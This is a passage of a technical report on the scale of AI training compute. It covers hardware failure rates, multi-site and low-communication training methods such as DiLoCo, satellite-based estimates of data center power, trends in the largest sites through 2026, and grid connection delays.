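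Chips and servers fail too. Meta is building a campus called Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings already work as one machine. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta was training its Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta has since improved the rate to one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, but it plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs. Even at the improved rate, a run on all of them would stop about every three minutes. If each stop wasted one minute, the run would lose nearly a third of its time.

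"Goodput" is the share of time that a training run spends on useful steps. Meta achieved more than 85% in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. If utilization is measured only while the run is making progress, 85% goodput would further reduce the example site's total, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

### Reasons that have little to do with training

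Large campuses would appeal to companies even if every training run could be split. The buildings can share a substation, spare parts, security guards and maintenance crews. The company negotiates with one utility and one set of local officials. Epoch AI suggests that a single 5 GW data center might be cheaper than five 1 GW ones in different places, partly because the developer needs regulatory approval only once.

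A large, tightly connected site is also more flexible. Its owner can use it for one huge training run, then divide it among hundreds of experiments or rent it out to answer customers' requests. Microsoft designed Fairwater for this switching, since training now includes several kinds of work with different requirements. Several small sites can handle most of those jobs, but not a job that needs constant communication among 200,000 chips. If researchers invent a training method that needs more communication than today's, only the owners of large sites will be able to use it at full scale.

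Utilities are often reluctant to build transmission lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and it can be easier to find 500 MW at each of ten sites than 5 GW at one. Companies therefore have a reason to find out how far apart the sites used for a training run can be.

### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Data parallelism is the natural way to split a run between sites, because the copies of the model communicate only once per step. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run split this way across 23 sites (the report's subtitle mentions "a dozen sites"). Each site is near an existing gas power plant in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fiber connects them.

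The 10 GW is facility power, enough for about 51,000 GB200 NVL72 racks with 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization for 100 days, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training took. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to pretrain a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for communication depends on the batch size. Published research finds that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, and Epoch AI extrapolates from this to a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5% to each step, or about 250 milliseconds.

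At two bytes per parameter, the gradient comes to 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). The time to synchronize is the travel time plus the time to send the data:

**4,800 km × 5 µs/km + 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 24 ms + 190 ms ≈ 215 ms**

So links of 6 petabits per second in each direction would be fast enough. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but capacity on land is cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, and the switches $120 million. Together that is $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

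Distance therefore adds little time to such a run, and bandwidth matters far more than signal travel time. But the result depends on the assumed batch size, which is 17 times DeepSeek's. If the largest useful batch were half that size, each step would last 2.4 seconds, and the same synchronization would add 9%. The power supply is also hypothetical. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could provide so much capacity and uses them to indicate how much might be available in the region.

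The design has a bigger gap in how it handles failures, because Epoch AI assumes that engineers have already worked out how to coordinate the chips within each site. At Meta's improved rate, 3.7 million GPUs would have an interruption every 53 seconds, and under strict synchronization each interruption could stall all 23 sites. The long-distance links could also fail.

Epoch AI concludes that splitting a training run between sites is feasible, but that developers will probably expand single sites to several gigawatts first. A split run is harder to engineer, and the fiber alone would need permits in many states. A week later, Epoch AI predicted that training at a single site would remain the norm for another two years, though it was far from certain of this.

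### Synchronizing less often

The 23-site design exchanges the full gradient at every step. A method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, avoids that. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

**outer gradient = average over sites of (parameters at the last synchronization − parameters now)**

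A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result. The optimizer also carries over some momentum from earlier updates, which works much better than simply averaging the copies. Synchronizing every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 24.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, sending one of 24 pieces in each step would mean moving 48 terabits every 4.8 seconds. A link of 10 terabits per second could carry that, which is one six-hundredth of the capacity in the original design.

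Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by dividing the chips into groups, called learners, that never wait for each other. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A chip failure affects only its own learner, which catches up later.

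The researchers simulated the effect on goodput, assuming that each chip fails once a year:

| Chips | Ordinary training, all chips stop | Ordinary training, continues without failed chips | Eight decoupled learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because ordinary training systems can already drop failed chips and keep running. Google's announcement (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) compares the new method's 88% with the 27% in the first column. The simulation also assumes a high failure rate of one per 8,760 hours, about six times the rate of interruptions Meta now reports. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 195,000 do in the simulation, and the new method's advantage over the middle column would be 10 to 16 percentage points instead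 of 30.

The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones, with an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% against 64.4% in the announcement's comparison. Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. The learners can also use different hardware. In one experiment, two generations of Google's chips shared a run, although the slowest learner trailed the fastest by 18% even before the researchers added delays.

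It is still unproven whether the method works as well for the largest models, which have trillions of parameters, as it does for a 12-billion-parameter model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) examines how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, and Douillard and colleagues find that their version compares better with ordinary training at larger sizes. That is encouraging, but their comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, and they simulated a million chips using thousands of real ones. Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), replaces exact synchronization with approximate mixing, which further reduces the time chips spend waiting and gives results that range from comparable to nearly identical.

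### What companies have done

Google has the longest public record of splitting training runs between sites. It trained its first Gemini model, released in 2023, across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across multiple buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four of them, close together, drawing between 20 and 200 MW in total. If so, Google didn't split the run to get around a single site's power limit, since many campuses could have supplied that much.

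Google also has clusters of sites that would suit larger runs. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. SemiAnalysis expected all four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

The Prometheus campus uses a milder form of splitting. It spreads a single training run across old data center halls, new AI buildings and quickly built temporary structures. Miles of fiber connect them, but they are close enough for ordinary synchronized training to work.

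Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant sites. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated fiber network connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft said large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. It had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the US in a year, and SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put its deals with fiber companies at over $10 billion. That is 25 times the cost of the network in Epoch AI's design, though Microsoft's fiber also serves its other business.

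In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This could mean a single pretraining run that spans the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, or a job whose stages run in different places. Microsoft's technical account emphasizes assigning different kinds of work to different sites, and it gives no figures for the size or speed of a run across both. The link between the sites is therefore good evidence of what Microsoft wants to be able to do, but weaker evidence of how it trains models now.

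Measured results come from smaller tests. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on 3,072 GPUs split between two data centers 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of its single-site speed. In 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two clusters of H200 chips over 83 km of fiber. DriveNets, which supplied the network, reports a capacity of 111 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in fiber. One such link has about a fiftieth of the capacity that Epoch AI's design needs between neighboring sites, but eleven times what the streaming method would need.

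These are all private links between large sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes them from projects in which volunteers or small companies pool their chips over the public internet. With a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection and a 100-millisecond delay, a site could send the full gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in one second. Internet projects therefore depend on methods like DiLoCo and train much smaller models than the leading companies do.

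### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining needs a single site the most, because every step changes every copy of the model. Reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, needs one much less. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. Each copy of the model works alone, often for minutes at a time, and returns only some text and a score.

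The chips that update the model still have to work closely together, but those that generate attempts can be almost anywhere, provided they receive new parameters from time to time. Sending a model with two trillion parameters at one byte each takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Attempts that start in the meantime come from a slightly outdated model, which RL methods can tolerate to a degree. The company Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that this works even over the internet by training its INTELLECT-2 model with RL on scattered computers.

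RL is also less vulnerable to failures, since losing one server interrupts only a few attempts and the rest can continue. Meta's goodput was above 90% in RL, compared with 85% in pretraining. The same is true of generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train other models. Epoch AI expects RL attempts and synthetic data to use much of the compute in a future 10 GW run, but it based its design on pure pretraining because that is the hardest case.

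Inference for customers doesn't require a large site. Each copy of a model fits in one or a few racks, and copies don't have to communicate with each other, so a company can add capacity wherever it finds power, including at sites too small or remote to help with pretraining.

### How far the largest campus limits the largest run

The size of a company's largest campus limits how much pretraining it can do without splitting the work, but it isn't a firm limit on the whole training run. A company that needs twice the compute can train for 180 days instead of 90 and release the model later. It can move RL attempts to other sites with little loss. It can also join campuses a few dozen miles apart, much as Google has joined buildings. Linking pretraining sites across 1,000 km has worked for a few thousand GPUs, but the evidence that it would work for millions still comes from calculations and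 simulations.

Companies may not need to split training between sites soon. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100e, half of what it expected Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to have. Splitting becomes useful earlier if construction there falls behind or if training compute grows more than fivefold a year. An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that a training run in 2030 could reach at most 3 × 10²⁹ operations on a single campus and 2 × 10³⁰, about seven times as many, across a network of sites.

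A company's largest training run can also be smaller than its largest site would allow. The site's owner may have rented part of it to other companies or need many of its chips to serve customers. Training Grok 4 took less than a tenth of the compute a gigawatt site can provide in three months. For a company with several well-connected campuses, the total compute it can spare for training is a better guide to its largest possible run than the size of any one campus.

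## How fast the largest sites are growing

Companies seldom publish the size of a campus, so outsiders have to estimate it. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a database of 13 large sites in the US, which has since grown to 99 sites. SemiAnalysis sells access to a broader database. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that it follows 5,000 facilities and uses software to check frequent satellite images for progress.

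### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI usually hears of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed they had found the site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, but it doesn't have rows of cooling units and diesel generators, or a large substation beside it.

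Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are too coarse to show equipment, but new ones arrive often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less show the individual fans on each cooling unit.

Permits provide information that the images can't, such as how many more buildings a company plans. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a site normally needs an air quality permit. Epoch AI can use this permit to find the number of generators and how much power each one supplies. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. However, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that, so an estimate based only on generators could be too low.

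Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to count, because the amount of heat it can remove indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The site's power then follows:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

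The overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives their rated capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute carries away 4,396 watts:

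**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW**

In most cases, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had also used those reference values to tune the model, so errors at new sites may well be larger.

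Misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for a building that it now lists at 369 MW. Amazon's standard buildings, including those at New Carlisle, have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment, so the model can't estimate their power.

A chip count gives a more trustworthy answer, but companies rarely provide one. The formula multiplies it by the power each chip's server draws, plus 14% for equipment outside the servers:

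**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is one of the few sites with a published chip count. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the count from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of what SpaceX calls "compute power". Epoch AI reads this as the power of the servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get the IT power, about 239 MW. Two later expansions added 220 MW and a little over 400 MW of server power. This brought the total to about 830 MW by June 2026, or 830 × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

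Three methods agreed to within about 11%, but in late November Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site by 32%, to 1,246 MW. Epoch AI lists this as a revision, not as construction progress, in *AI data centers updates*, the database's log of changes. Most of the increase comes from an extra 145,000 B300 chips.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 710 and 1,400 MW.

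Compute is harder to estimate than power when a site's owner hasn't said which chips it uses. Epoch AI then assumes the site has whatever chips the company was buying a quarter earlier. In November 2026, it cut its compute estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had concluded that most of the chips were different types from those it had assumed. Its power estimate hardly changed (199 to 197 MW).

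### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI estimates facility power at 147 MW for each building at Stargate Abilene. It chose this figure from six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW, some based on companies' statements and others on its cooling and chip models.

Two rough calculations give a power per building close to the chosen value. First, a building with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2,088 watts each needs 104 MW of IT power, or 146 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Second, the campus has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, and dividing their combined 1,200 MW among eight buildings gives 150 MW each. Using the highest of the six estimates would have put the whole campus at 1.52 GW instead of 1.18 GW.

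Later company statements support the lower figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports an IT power of 103 MW per building, citing Crusoe, the developer. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW in total, which works out to 103 MW per building.

The dates are less certain than the sizes, because a satellite image can show that a building is finished but not that the chips inside are running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, and in mid-April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted four buildings as operating. But on April 22 Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of operations in Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

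Epoch AI counts Abilene's last two buildings as operating from November 1, 2026, but no company has confirmed that date. It assumed they would take as long as Building 3 had taken from a similar stage of construction. A quarter of Abilene's 824 MW therefore depends on an estimated date. About an eighth of New Carlisle's capacity also depends on estimates, because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the operating dates of the two newest buildings mostly on when their roofs went on.

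### Leading supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Epoch AI trusts its site database to include most record holders only from 2024 on. For earlier years the best source is Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who gathered public data on about 500 systems. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. To measure growth at the top, they took the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, between January 2019 and March 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each quantity:

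- Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5 times a year, which is a doubling every nine months (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7 times).
- Power doubled every 13 months, or roughly every year (1.6 to 2.2 times a year).
- The number of chips grew 1.6 times a year, and so did the performance of each chip.

If power doubles in a year while the number of chips grows 1.6 times, the power used per chip must rise by about a quarter. The growth in site power thus came from both more chips and higher power use per chip.

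A separate Epoch AI analysis of 60 leading systems, using largely the same data, found that power grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.1. Each analysis covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The result doesn't depend much on companies' own power figures, because these closely matched figures calculated from the chips for systems that had both, with a correlation of 0.98.

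Growth is slower when measured only between record holders. Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the largest in January 2019 at 13 MW, and xAI's Colossus was the largest in March 2025 at about 300 MW. That is a 23-fold increase in a little over six years, or a doubling about every 16 months. The trend among newly opened systems is steeper because the biggest machines of 2017 and 2018 were unusually large for their time.

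### Record sites since 2024

The buildup that followed ChatGPT shows up in the site database. Epoch AI looked for the single site with the most compute at each date, starting with the launch of Colossus 1 in August 2024. Its data, from June 2026, mark nine records as observed:

| Date | Site | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
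| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 27, 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

(Epoch AI's description of the method mentions ten past observations, but these nine are enough to reproduce its published trend.) The fit is a straight line through the logarithms, which is the same as this exponential:

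**record compute ≈ 93,000 H100e × 3.3^(years since August 11, 2024)**

Growth of 3.3 times a year is a doubling every seven months. The trend is based on only nine data points, each of them uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for the record holders to be correct to within a factor of 1.3 for compute and three months for the date. To measure the effect of this uncertainty, it ran 1,000 simulations, randomly shifting the sizes and dates of all the sites and refitting the trend to the new record holders each time. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. It also thinks the data probably lack at least one record holder, perhaps a large site outside the US.

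Choosing only record holders also adds a bias, because the record at any date is the highest of many uncertain estimates and so tends to go to a site that Epoch AI has overestimated. Prometheus may be an example. The June analysis put it at 760,000 H100e in May 2026, but the log of changes lists it at only 536,000 until November 30, when it rose to 770,000. Replacing the May record with Colossus 2, which was then estimated to have 1.11 million H100e in June, raises the growth rate only from 3.3 to 3.5 times a year.

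The record has kept up with the trend since then. Extended to early December 2026, the fitted line reaches about 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI now credits Colossus 2 with 1.475 million. But the match depends on the November revision, because the older figure of 1.11 million would put the record about a quarter below the line.

Power has grown more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. The site histories are consistent with that rate. New Carlisle had 398 MW in June 2025, and Colossus 2 had about three times as much, 1,246 MW, 17 months later in late November 2026.

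| What grew | Period | Sample | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of leading supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 57 systems in the top ten when new | 1.9–2.0× | 13 months |
| Performance of leading supercomputers (16-bit) | 2019 to March 2025 | The same 57 systems | 2.5× | 9 months |
| IT power of the largest site | Since mid-2024 | Record holders | 2.3× | 10 months |
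| Compute of the largest site (8-bit) | August 2024 to May 2026 | Nine records | 3.3× | 7 months |

Much of the gap between the table's two compute growth rates, 2.5 and 3.3 times a year, probably comes from what each trend counts rather than from faster growth. Pilz and colleagues included government and university machines, whose compute grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 for company systems. When they measured company systems in the fastest number format each chip supports, they got 3.0 times a year. That figure is the closest match to Epoch AI's newer trend, because companies own all the recent record sites, and it is within the simulated range of 2.3 to 5.1. The difference in power growth, about 2.0 versus 2.3 times a year, is also too small to be sure that growth has accelerated.

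### How much comes from power and how much from chips

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in power leaves the contribution of better chips:

**3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year**

The largest site's compute has been doubling every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, power accounts for about 70% of that growth and efficiency for the other 30%. Efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so a site with a fixed power supply would need about two years to double its compute through better chips alone.

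The 1.4 estimate is weak if it rests only on the two trend lines. If compute grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, the bottom of the simulated range, better chips would account for none of the growth. At the top of the range, efficiency would have to more than double every year.

The division is also partly circular, because Epoch AI derives the compute of most sites from their power and an assumed chip efficiency.

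The chips' data sheets offer better support. A gigawatt of H100s provides 688,000 H100e, about what Colossus 1 could get per gigawatt when it opened in September 2024. Colossus 2 gets 1.18 million per gigawatt, which is 1.7 times as much after a little over two years, or growth of about 1.3 times a year.

Efficiency has improved at about the same rate over a longer period. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of leading supercomputers grew 1.34 times a year (interval 1.25 to 1.43). Nearly all of that came from better chips, since cooling and power conversion improved by less than 5% a year.

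These numbers don't have to agree exactly, because the samples differ. Pilz and colleagues covered six years and three generations of NVIDIA chips, and they measured efficiency against the power of the whole facility. The record sites cover about two years, and the main change in that time was the step from the H100 to Blackwell, so the yearly rate depends heavily on where the period starts and ends. The power record and the compute record can also belong to different sites. New Carlisle set the power record in June 2025 with Trainium chips, which deliver less compute per watt than NVIDIA's, so it used more power than a site with Blackwell chips would have needed for the same compute. A forecast that starts from site power can reasonably assume that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, with more evidence for the lower end.

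### The largest sites at the end of 2026

These are Epoch AI's five largest operating sites by IT power, as of November 30, 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
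| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than a gigawatt of IT power, but all three sites, including Abilene, exceed a gigawatt of facility power.

The ranking of the top two sites is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first because it still listed Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. The current 20% gap between them is well within the typical error.

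Another ranking counts the capacity each site will have when it is complete. This table updates the November 6 list with the revisions Epoch AI made later that month:

| Site | Chip owner | Planned IT power | Planned compute (H100e) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2,064 MW | 5.2 million | Fourth quarter of 2029 |
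| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | First quarter of 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,776 MW | 2.1 million | 2027 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | – | 2028 |

The planned sites would get far more compute from each watt. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to open with newer chips, which would give it 2.5 million H100e per gigawatt, twice as much as Abilene. If those chips arrive late, the site could have all of its planned power but much less compute than planned.

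Such plans can change substantially within a year, as they did at Fairwater Wisconsin. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Microsoft has redrawn the plan to include 11 buildings. The projected completion date of mid-May 2028 is based on the assumption that the nine newest will take two years to build.

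Which site counts as the largest can also depend on where its boundaries are drawn. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since arranged with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI lists the two as separate data centers with different chip owners. Its June data projected that Microsoft's site would reach 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. Counted as one campus, the two would have about 2.5 million H100e, more than the full planned size of Colossus 2.

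### A pause in the records until late 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected three new records to follow in quick succession: 2.0 million H100e at the Goodnight site in Texas in October 2027, 3.5 million at the developer QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November, and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028.

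The pause came partly because Colossus 2, at 1.11 million H100e in mid-2026, was almost 30% above the trend line. The record could stay unchanged for a few months before falling below the line, but it would have been well below by the following autumn. The line reaches about 5 million H100e at the start of 2028. Hyperion's 3.7 million would have been nearly 30% short of that, although Epoch AI described the sites due around the end of 2027 as a return to the trend.

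The gap now looks different because Colossus 2 may break its own record. In August 2026, Epoch AI expected a third building there to be ready in late February 2027. The November revision raised the site's planned total to 2.12 million H100e. If the building is ready on time, the record would be slightly above the trend line in early 2027, and the pause would begin then.

The schedules of the sites expected to pass Colossus 2 by a wide margin have become less certain. In the June data, the Cedar Rapids site was due to open in mid-November 2026 with 990,000 H100e, which would have made it the third largest in the world by compute, but it is missing from the top five that Epoch AI published two weeks after that date. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now gives the fourth quarter of 2029 for Hyperion's full capacity, although part of it could open earlier. If these sites are delayed much further, Fairwater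 Wisconsin could be the next to pass Colossus 2 by a wide margin, in the spring of 2028. Its 4.5 million H100e would then be more than 40% below the trend line.

For later years, a shortfall like this may come more from what the list leaves out than from the industry itself. Epoch AI includes a site only after construction has started, and the largest ones now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction has therefore not begun at many of the sites that will open in 2029. A list of construction sites drawn up in January 2025 would have left out Colossus 2, where crews began clearing land in late February 2025. By June 2026, it had the most compute of any site in the world.

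Plans for sites already on the list can grow too. On December 2, 2026, Epoch AI raised its figures for Google's own site in Cedar Rapids from 261 to 582 MW of planned capacity and from 670,000 to 2.5 million H100e of planned compute. The revision moved the site from a mid-sized project to one with more planned compute than Colossus 2.

The list is therefore likely to be too optimistic for the next year or so, because it includes most of the large sites that could open, and some will be late. From about 2029 it is likely to be too pessimistic, because many of the sites that will matter haven't broken ground. Epoch AI trusts the data to cover the true record holders only through 2028. Epoch reviewed every known site that could plausibly take the record by then, including possible expansions, and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than 3.3 times a year.

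## How electricity supply limits the pace of building

Whether the planned sites open on time depends largely on when they get electricity. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states, from Illinois to New Jersey and Virginia. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) estimates that gigawatt-scale demand can appear within 12 to 18 months. The power plants to supply it take much longer to build.

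### From application to first power

A developer that wants 1 GW from the grid applies to the local utility. Engineers add the load to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out which upgrades would prevent that and how much they would cost. Many developers drop out when they see the estimate. For the rest, engineers do a second study to determine how to connect the site to the grid. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts on the upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes roughly this process for power plants and large customers, which wait in separate queues.

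Grid operators have mostly handled connection requests in the order they arrive, and applying costs little, so developers file speculative requests, or several for the same project in different places. In October 2025, data center requests to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, totaled 143.5 GW. The highest demand ERCOT had served was 85.9 GW. When a project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it, because they had assumed that the grid upgrades planned for it would be built.

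The site also needs a substation with large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and sometimes new transmission lines. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get the equipment. By then the developer may have posted a large letter of credit, but the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

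If the region has no spare generating capacity, somebody has to build a power plant too.

| Step | Wait |
|---|---|
| Connecting a data center of more than 100 MW in Northern Virginia | More than 7 years (2025) |
| Connecting a power plant | 55 months (median, 2023), up from under 20 in 2005 |
| Delivery of a gas turbine or a power plant's main transformer | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months |
| Developing a gas power plant | At least 4 years, up from about 2 |

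The local utility quoted the first figure, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. The second comes from Works in Progress and the last two from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Some of these waits overlap, so a developer's total wait can be shorter than their sum.

### Energy, peak capacity and connections

US power plants have enough capacity to supply much more energy over a whole year. A site that draws a steady 1 GW uses only about 0.2% of the country's yearly electricity total of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh). That total averages 457 GW over the year, while the plants have a combined capacity of 1,318 GW. Many of them can't run all the time, since solar panels produce nothing at night, but others could run more. Coal plants produced only 42% of their maximum output in 2023, according to *The Electricity Supply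 Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Supply is much tighter in the few hours when demand peaks, such as a summer heat wave or a freezing winter dawn. Grid operators plan for those hours by counting effective capacity:

**effective capacity = rated capacity × share the operator can count on when supply is tightest**

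According to CSIS, PJM counts 95% of nuclear plants' rated capacity toward meeting peak demand, compared with 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Covering 1 GW of new peak demand therefore takes about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country as a rough adjustment and found that effective capacity has stagnated since 2010, and may have fallen, even though rated capacity grew by 172 GW.

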